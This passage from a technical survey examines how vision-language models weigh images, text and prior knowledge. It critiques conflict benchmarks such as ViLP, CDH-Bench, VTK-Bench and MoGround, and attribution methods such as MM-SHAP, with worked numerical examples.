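$$S_{\text{LP}} = \frac{\text{items that pass all four stages}}{\text{items that pass the first three}}$$

A high score means little reliance on the prior. GPT-4o reached 89.8 percent.

The checks can change how two models compare. Without them, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP-7B passed the final stage almost equally often, at 20.9 and 21.0 percent. Among items that passed the checks, LLaVA-1.5-13B reached 42.0 percent and InstructBLIP-7B only 14.6 percent, so many of LLaVA's failures had other causes. However, LLaVA's higher score covers only about a quarter of the benchmark, because it passed the knowledge check on 59.9 percent of the items and the willingness check on 40.9 percent of those.

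The recognition check is also limited because it covers only the statue, not the sword. A model that recognises the statue but can't make out what it is holding passes the check, and the benchmark may then attribute its wrong answer to a language prior. The willingness check doesn't rule this out, because the added sentence mentions the sword and a model with a strong text bias could pass by following that sentence.

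### ViLP: one question with three pictures

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions with three generated pictures each. One picture fits the usual answer, and the other two require unusual ones. For a question about the shape of a soccer ball, the usual answer is a sphere, but one picture shows a ball shaped like a ring. Models answer in a single word, and the scoring program accepts synonyms and plurals.

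The designers set three conditions for an unusual answer. In simplified form, with $Q$ for the question, $I$ for the picture and a different threshold $\delta$ for each condition, they are

$$P(\text{usual} \mid Q) \ge \delta_1 \qquad P(\text{unusual} \mid Q, I) \ge \delta_2 \qquad P(\text{unusual} \mid Q) \le \delta_4$$

The question alone should strongly suggest the usual answer, and the picture should clearly show an unusual one that nobody would guess without it. How likely each answer seems is judged by what people would expect, not by what a particular model knows. People answered about 98 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 66.2 percent. The human score shows that the pictures are clear to people, but it doesn't prove that every model can recognise the unusual feature.

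Before each question, ViLP also states a fact that points to the usual answer. If a model then calls the ring-shaped ball a sphere, the cause could be its training or the stated fact. The benchmark therefore can't fully separate a language prior from the influence of the prompt.

### CDH-Bench: matched normal and unusual pictures

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 pairs of generated pictures. The pictures in each pair are as similar as possible except for one unusual feature, such as a sixth finger, a mouse hunting a cat or a blue banana. The model receives one picture at a time, with the same question for both.

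The benchmark calculates how much accuracy a model loses on the unusual pictures, and how many of its errors there consist of giving the usual answer:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{Acc}(\text{normal}) - \text{Acc}(\text{unusual})}{\text{Acc}(\text{normal})} \qquad \text{collapse rate} = \frac{\text{errors that match the usual answer}}{\text{all errors on unusual pictures}}$$

The next table shows multiple-choice results in percent. The last column is the share of all unusual pictures for which the model chose the usual answer, calculated by multiplying the error rate on those pictures by the collapse rate.

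| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, unusual | Collapse rate | Usual answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 81.7 | 58.2 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.6 | 74.4 | 81.7 | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 58.9 | 73.2 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0 | 64.7 | 85.9 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.3 | 53.3 | 78.6 | 36.7 |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 both chose the usual answer for about 30 percent of the unusual pictures. GPT-5.4 has a lower collapse rate only because it made more errors of other kinds.

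Each question has three wrong options, so the collapse rate would be 33 percent if errors were spread evenly. All the models are well above this, but not every error that matches the usual answer comes from a prior. A model that miscounts six fingers will most likely arrive at five, which is also the usual answer. The matched normal picture shows that the model can handle an ordinary hand, but it doesn't show that the model can make out a sixth finger.

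Another problem with the yes/no version is that, in the published examples, "yes" is always the answer that fits prior knowledge, as in "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" A model that always said yes would get every normal picture right and every unusual one wrong, so it would seem to depend entirely on priors. A tendency to say no, by contrast, would raise the score on unusual pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that such caution may explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on unusual pictures (90.3 percent) than on normal ones (87.7 percent) in this format.

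Generated pictures may also differ from photographs in ways that affect the models. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses edited versions of real photographs, such as one of a squirrel with quills in place of soft fur. Qwen3-VL-32B answered 55.4 percent of the questions about such changes correctly, and 63.4 percent when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning helped most of the tested models on this task, although it usually made them worse at counting many similar objects. Some questions mention the usual fact or wrongly assume that it holds in the picture, so the scores on this task also mix text bias with language priors.

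### VTK-Bench: a different answer for each source

Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VTK-Bench*, built a test that separates the two. They extended ViLP's material to 300 items, each with a usual answer and two unusual ones. The name stands for visual information, text and knowledge. For the drone, option A is four propellers, B is six and C is eight. Each item has four stages:

| Stage | Picture | Prompt | Option A | Option B | Option C |
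|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | Four | Says four | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Knowledge check | None | Asks for the usual number | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| First conflict | Eight | Says six | Prior | Text | Image |
| Second conflict | Six | Says eight | Prior | Image | Text |

The conflict stages test a model only on the items where it passed both checks. The discrete score is the share of its answers that agree with each source. The probability-based score uses the probabilities the model gives the options before it answers. Suppose these are 0.50 for the option that matches the image, 0.30 for the one that matches prior knowledge and 0.10 for the one that matches the text, with the rest on other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 56, 33 and 11 percent, whereas the discrete score counts the whole answer for the image.

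These are discrete scores for seven of the 11 open models, in percent:

| Model | Items that passed both checks | Image | Text | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.7 | 79.7 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94.3 | 69.9 | 1.8 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.0 | 63.9 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.7 | 55.7 | 10.5 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.3 | 37.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.0 | 34.2 | 13.7 | 52.1 |
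| Qwen3-VL-2B | 95.7 | 17.9 | 39.6 | 42.5 |

Across all 11 models, 18 to 52 percent of the answers agreed with the prior and 2 to 40 percent with the text. In every model, more answers agreed with the prior than with the text. Within the Qwen3-VL family, text bias fell steadily with size, while the share of answers that agreed with the prior rose from the 2B to the 4B model and then fell.

The probability-based scores rank the models in almost the same order as the discrete scores, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.99. The text's share is higher in the probability-based scores for eight of the 11 models, by up to about 4 percentage points. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's text share rises from 13.7 to 17.8 percent.

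### A preference for option A

The design is flawed because option A is correct in both checks and represents the prior in both conflict stages. A model that always picked A would pass both checks on every item and be scored as 100 percent prior-driven, even if it processed neither the picture nor the question.

A partial habit would also distort the scores. If a model picked A out of habit on 20 percent of the items and followed the image on the rest, its prior share would be 20 percent, slightly more than Gemma 4's. Habitual picks of B would be split equally between text and image, because those two swap places between the conflict stages. Lu and colleagues write that changing the roles of the options reduces the dependence on position, which is true of B and C but not of A in the conflict stages.

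CDH-Bench shuffles its answer options, so its results give some evidence that the share of answers matching prior knowledge is not just due to a preference for option A. Those results imply that the four Qwen3-VL models in the table chose the usual answer for 46 to 56 percent of the unusual pictures. Shuffling the options in VTK-Bench in a similar way would show how much of its figure depends on the option's letter.

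The two checks also don't show that a model can interpret the pictures. In the consistency check, the picture, the prompt and common knowledge all support A, so a model could pass without using the picture. The other check has no picture. A model that can't count eight propellers could therefore pass both and then guess four, and the error would be classed as a language prior.

VTK-Bench also finds much less text bias than Deng and colleagues did. LLaVA-NeXT-8B chose the image's answer 42.5 percent of the time and the text's answer 9.6 percent, which gives a text preference ratio of 9.6/52.1, or 18 percent. The related LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 86 percent in the earlier study. The two models are built on different language models, but the tests also differ. The earlier study's example of green broccoli on a pizza is plausible, while the text in VTK-Bench contradicts common knowledge as well as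 the image. How often a model follows false text may depend greatly on how believable the text is.

### MoGround: when only one source has the answer

Text can also mislead a model without contradicting the picture. *Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions whose answer is only in the image or only in the text. In one example, a painting of flowers and a bird's nest has a caption that mentions the nest. The question is how many eggs are in the nest, which only the painting shows.

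An AI model wrote the questions, which were then answered in a separate pass with the image alone, the text alone and both. A question about the picture stayed in the dataset only if the answer was correct with the image and with both, but wrong with the text alone. Filtering removed about three quarters of the candidates and left 3,418 questions, about 60 percent of which depend on the picture. Two people checked a sample of 250 and found that at least 96 percent met the requirement.

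The distraction rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly from one source alone but gets wrong once the other is added. The table covers questions that require the picture:

| Model | Accuracy, image only | Distraction rate | Answers spoiled by the caption | Answers corrected | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88% | 3.4% | 61 | 37 | −1.2 points |
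| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 5.4% | 96 | 39 | −2.8 points |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68% | 10.8% | 152 | 98 | −2.6 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46% | 13.6% | 128 | 107 | −1.0 points |

LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest distraction rate but lost the least accuracy, because adding the caption changed nearly as many of its answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Since the captions don't contain the answers, many of these changes may come from the model's instability rather than a preference for text. Meaningless filler of the same length changed an average of 3.6 percent of correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 7.8 percent for the real captions. Roughly half of the measured distraction therefore seems to depend on the captions' content.

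Irrelevant pictures can distract models too. The team tested this on harder questions, because the models answered nearly all the text questions in the main dataset correctly. Four of seven models were clearly more distracted by pictures than by text, two were more distracted by text, and one showed no clear difference. Models were usually more distracted when answering from the source they handled less well. Over 70 combinations of model, subject and source, a straight line fits the results closely:

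$$\text{distraction rate} \approx 27 - 0.26 \times \text{accuracy from the relevant source alone}$$

An accuracy of 90 percent predicts a distraction rate of about 4 percent, and an accuracy of 60 percent predicts about 11 percent. Reducing image resolution had the same effect within a single model, so it is less likely that some other difference between models explains the pattern.

Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, had distraction rates of 9.1 and 11.7 percent on questions with captions written to suggest a wrong option, compared with an average of 27.4 percent for the open models. The test had only 63 picture questions, so the two rates correspond to about 5 and 7 answers, a difference too small to show which model is more robust.

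Instructions helped little, as in the study by Deng and colleagues. When the prompt warned that the caption might be irrelevant, the average distraction rate on the test questions rose slightly, from 7.6 to 8.3 percent. Step-by-step reasoning raised it to 12.0 percent. Training on other questions from the dataset lowered it to 3.7 percent and hardly changed scores on four general benchmarks.

### When following the text is reasonable

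Following the text can help a model answer correctly. Text that matched the image raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 79.5 to 92.3 percent. MoGround's text questions cover facts that can't be read from an image, such as the year of a painting or the age of a patient, so a model that ignored all captions would do badly on them.

How much weight the text deserves depends on how clear the picture is and how reliable the text is. Suppose the drone can only have six or eight propellers, and the user, who says six, is right 90 percent of the time. If the photograph is blurred and alone makes eight 60 percent likely, the odds of six against eight become

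$$\frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 6$$

Six is then about 86 percent likely, so the model should follow the user. If the photograph is sharp and makes eight 99 percent likely, the odds of six are only 0.09 and the model should follow the picture. The calculation assumes that the user's errors are independent of the photograph's quality. A user looking at the same blurred picture adds much less information than one who owns the drone.

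A model should put less trust in text from someone with a reason to deceive. Deng and colleagues tested models that identify a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's code. A phishing site can put a false brand name in that code. When the code contained one, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4 to 41.4 percent, while GPT-4o's remained at about 89 percent.

Relying on prior knowledge can be sensible. If a photograph hides part of a hand, five fingers is a good guess because most hands have five. Relying on prior knowledge does harm where exceptions matter, as in medical imaging or inspecting products for defects. Conflict benchmarks try to exclude the cases where it is reasonable by using pictures that are clear to people, but these pictures may still be unclear to a model.

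In the drone example, the most useful answer might be that the picture shows eight propellers although the prompt says six. VTK-Bench accepts only a single letter as an answer, so a model can't mention the disagreement. The benchmark therefore gives the same score to a model that would point it out in conversation and one that would silently ignore the user's statement.

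## Dividing an answer between image and text

Conflict tests work only when the image and the text disagree. Attribution methods can also analyse ordinary questions, including those a model gets wrong. They estimate each modality's contribution, which is the share of the output they assign to the image or to the text.

### MM-SHAP: averaging the effect of each part

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) argue in *MM-SHAP* that accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model uses an image. If an answer is wrong both with and without the image, the image gain for that question is zero, even though the model may have used the image and misread it. Their method uses only the model's output value, such as the probability of its answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

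It uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are text tokens and image patches. The calculation has four steps:

1. A program hides some of the parts, replacing text tokens with a placeholder and turning image patches black.
2. For each part, it compares the output with and without that part, while varying which other parts are visible, and averages the differences.
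3. It takes the absolute value of each average and adds these up for each modality.
4. It divides each modality's sum by the total.

With $n$ parts, a set $S$ of visible parts and the output value $v(S)$, the value of part $j$ and the text share are

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big] \qquad \text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{all}} |\phi_j|}$$

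The number of possible sets doubles with each additional part, so the program samples only about twice as many sets as there are parts.

Suppose there are just two parts, the question "What is on the kitchen counter?" and the photograph. These are made-up probabilities for the answer "kettle":

| Visible | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 |
| Question only | 0.40 |
| Photograph only | 0.30 |
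| Both | 0.90 |

The question adds 0.30 when the photograph is hidden and 0.60 when it is visible, an average of 0.45. The photograph adds 0.20 when the question is hidden and 0.50 when it is visible, an average of 0.35. The two averages sum to 0.80, so the text share is 0.45/0.80, or 56 percent, and the image share is 44 percent.

The question alone accounts for 0.30 of the increase from 0.10 to 0.90, and the photograph alone accounts for 0.20. The remaining 0.30 appears only when both are visible. The Shapley formula splits this joint effect equally between them. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) instead calculates a separate interaction score for each pair of an image patch and a text token. These scores show which words and regions work together, but the number of model runs grows with the number of patches times the number of tokens.

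### Text shares from 50 to 97 percent

In the 2022 study, the text share on VQA, a common set of questions about photographs, was 51.5 percent for LXMERT and 66.7 percent for ALBEF. Both are older models that don't write free text.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to models that write their answers token by token. They calculate Shapley values for every token of the answer, scale them to be comparable and average them. They tested four models on 100 VQA questions and also asked each model to explain its answer afterwards. The results, in percent, were:

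| Model | Accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86 | 85 | 83 |
| BakLLaVA | 72 | 87 | 63 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61 | 89 | 84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39 | 97 | 69 |

The image counted for more in the explanations than in the answers, especially for BakLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral.

mPLUG-Owl3's text share of 85 percent is probably high because the question specifies the task, such as naming a colour or counting chairs. Hiding words therefore changes the output greatly even when the answer itself comes from the picture. The high share doesn't mean that mPLUG-Owl3 could answer most of these questions without the picture. LXMERT, which was trained specifically for VQA, got only 31 percent right without it.

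### Decomposing information instead of hiding inputs

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, don't hide anything. They collect a model's internal vectors for the text, the image and the output, and group each kind into clusters. They then measure how much the text and image clusters reveal about the output cluster, and split this information into four amounts:

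- unique text information ($U_T$), which only the text provides;
- unique image information ($U_I$), which only the image provides;
- redundant information ($R$), which either source provides;
- synergistic information ($S$), which only the two together provide.

To separate these, an algorithm considers all joint distributions that keep the observed relationship between text and output and between image and output. It looks for the one in which text and image together reveal the least about the output. The amount by which the real data exceed this minimum is the synergy. The four amounts add up to the total, but the share uses only two of them:

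$$I(\text{text}, \text{image}; \text{output}) = R + U_T + U_I + S \qquad \text{text share} = \frac{U_T}{U_T + U_I}$$

Text shares, in percent, were about 55 on the two general question sets, VQA and GQA, and somewhat higher for the smallest model, SmolVLM:

| Model | VQA | GQA | ScienceQA | NLVR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 53.6 | 56.4 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| BLIP | 55.5 | 54.6 | 52.9 | 53.8 |
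| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.2 | 57.9 | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| SmolVLM-500M | 60.9 | 58.3 | 53.3 | 65.2 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B has a text share of 59 percent here, while BakLLaVA, which has the same architecture but a different language model, had 87 percent under MM-SHAP. Most of this gap is probably due to the difference in method.

Leaving out synergy is a serious limitation for visual questions. Suppose kettles are green or red equally often, and the question is equally often "Is the kettle green?" or "Is the kettle red?" Whether the answer is yes can't be predicted from the question alone or the picture alone. All the information about the answer is synergistic, so both unique amounts are zero and the share is undefined.

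Another test casts doubt on whether the share reflects useful information. When Amit and colleagues replaced the text with meaningless filler, the average text share fell only from 57.4 to 52.3 percent. Adding noise to the image raised the image share from 42.6 to 44.9 percent. One published example also doesn't fit the formula. For a question about a surfer's wetsuit, the unique amounts are 0.63 for text and 0.52 for the image, which gives a text share of 55 percent, but the paper lists 37 percent.

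### Attention to visual tokens

Another approach is to add up the attention that visual tokens receive. The result depends on whether one reports the total or the average per token. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) report averages for PaliGemma-3B, which turns an image into 1,024 visual tokens. Depending on the layer, the average text token received 0.0047 to 0.0061 of the attention and the average visual token 0.0002 to 0.0013. Text receives more attention per token, but 1,024 visual tokens at 0.0005 each would together receive 51 percent. At the highest reported average they would receive 133 percent, which is impossible, so at least some of the published figures can't refer to 1,024 visual tokens.

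Even a correct total of the attention weights would not measure how much the image or text influenced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank compare attention to the amount of salt in a dish, since a pinch can change the taste. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word or image region made an answer less likely. And because each layer mixes information between tokens, a text token in a later layer may carry content from the image.

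Shanbhag and colleagues also switched off the attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own weights) that attended most to the image. A judge model rated 83 percent of captions as accurate with all heads on and 66 percent with 20 switched off. For answers to questions, it rated 68 percent as accurate in both cases, and 72 percent with 5 or 10 heads switched off. A head's attention to the image therefore predicted its influence on captions but not on answers, although the remaining heads may have compensated.

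### Probes for answers that would not change

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a model's internal vectors whether the model would have given the same answer without the image. They used probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a property from such vectors.

To label the responses, the team ran each question with and without its image. A response counts as mirage-like if both runs give the same answer in similar words, and as non-mirage-like if the model, without the image, says it can't answer or is uncertain. They dropped all other cases. They also reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings about the same image where one led to a mirage-like response and the other did not. These pairs make it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the topic.

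The table compares linear probes trained on these pairs with a classifier given only the words of the response. Random guessing gives about 50 percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe | Response text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
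| Qwen3-VL-32B | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The internal vectors seem to contain some information beyond the wording, most clearly on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. Another type of probe reached 71 to 97 percent, but it compares the vectors from a run with the image and a run without it, and anyone who has both runs can compare the answers directly.

As with other no-image tests, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that some mirage-like answers come from the question text alone and others from a false internal picture that the question evokes, but their evidence is only correlational.

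### Finding the stage at which a model goes wrong

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, look for the point at which a model fails to use what it sees. Their models fill in a missing word in a caption. In one example, the caption is "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but a model may choose "volleyball" because it fits the beach. The study asks about four stages separately:

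| Stage | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the evidence | Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes |
| Connect it to the right people | Are the women playing soccer? | Yes |
| Reject the misleading alternative | Are the women playing volleyball? | No |
| Decide | Fill in the caption | Soccer |

Fang and colleagues studied cases in which a model guessed the wrong word from the caption alone. They compared a biased group, in which the model kept that word after receiving the image, with a group in which it corrected itself. Averaged over four models, accuracy in the biased group was lower by 9.8 points at the first stage, 10.7 at the second and 33.7 at the third.

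The large gap at the third stage suggests that models often fail to rule out the alternative. But a tendency to say yes would also produce high scores at the first two stages and a low score at the third. Gemma 3 4B fits that pattern, with scores of 93, 88 and 16 percent in the biased group. That tendency would not explain why the biased group also did worse at the first two stages.

Even when a model answered all the questions from the first three stages correctly, it sometimes filled in the wrong word. This was somewhat more common when the caption alone made the wrong word at least 99 times as probable as the right one, with accuracy 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower, depending on the model. The largest difference, 89 correct answers out of 99 with such captions compared with 42 out of 43 otherwise, could be due to chance.

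The example also shows why more attention to the image may not help. Volleyball is in the photograph, so a model could rely heavily on the image and still choose the wrong sport.

### What a modality share does not show

MM-SHAP drops the sign of each effect, so readers can't tell from a share whether the image helped or misled the model. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither input, 0.70 with only the question, 0.05 with only the image and 0.40 with both. The image's Shapley value is −0.175 and the question's is 0.475. The image's share is 27 percent, the same as if its value were +0.175. Parcalabescu and Frank found almost no correlation between text share and accuracy on most of their tests (about 0.02). One version of ALBEF rejected every correct caption, but its text share was an unremarkable 62 percent.

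Hiding parts also creates inputs unlike those in training. The outline of a black patch can suggest what lies underneath, as the earlier tests with blacked-out objects showed. Most of the calculation uses inputs with many parts hidden, because the Shapley formula gives equal weight to every number of visible parts. With 36 text tokens and 36 patches, only 1/72 of the weight in a part's value goes to the effect of removing that part alone from the complete input.

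How a program cuts up the image can also change the result. In the kitchen example, the photograph had a value of 0.35. If the program cuts it into two halves with values of 0.60 and −0.25, the sum is still 0.35, but the absolute values add up to 0.85, so the text share falls from 56 to 35 percent. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this problem by using roughly as many patches as text tokens. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) cuts the image into objects instead, which makes the parts easier to interpret but lets their number vary from image to image.

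Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, show how much the choice of total or average matters. They applied Shapley values to multiple-choice questions about videos, with whole frames and words as the parts, and divided the output between the video, the question and the answer options. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, the video's share was:

| Model | Frames | Share from totals | Share from averages per part |
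|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% |

By totals, VideoLLaMA3 relies on the video more than InternVideo does. By averages, the order reverses.

### An even split with high accuracy without images

Shapley values can attribute a model's output almost equally to text and image even when the model keeps most of its accuracy without images, because either source alone may be enough for the answer. Suppose a model gives "kettle" a probability of 0.20 with neither the question nor the photograph, 0.85 with the question alone, 0.80 with the photograph alone and 0.90 with both. The Shapley values are 0.375 for the question and 0.325 for the photograph, a split of 54 to 46 percent. Yet removing the photograph lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.85, and the model still answers "kettle".

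The image gets 46 percent of the credit mainly because the image would have helped if the question had been hidden. The decomposition by Amit and colleagues can give an even split for a different reason. If 0.8 bits of information are redundant and each source adds 0.1 bits of its own, the split is 50 to 50, although the text alone provides 0.9 of the 1.0 bits.

Pollard and Wray report a similar case. On HD-EPIC, a set of questions about kitchen videos, the video accounted for 36 percent of VideoLLaMA3's output, slightly more than an even third, but hiding it lowered accuracy only from 35 to 30 percent, or by 3 of 60 questions. By contrast, LXMERT's accuracy on VQA fell from 72.5 to 31 percent without the image, even though its text share was close to half.
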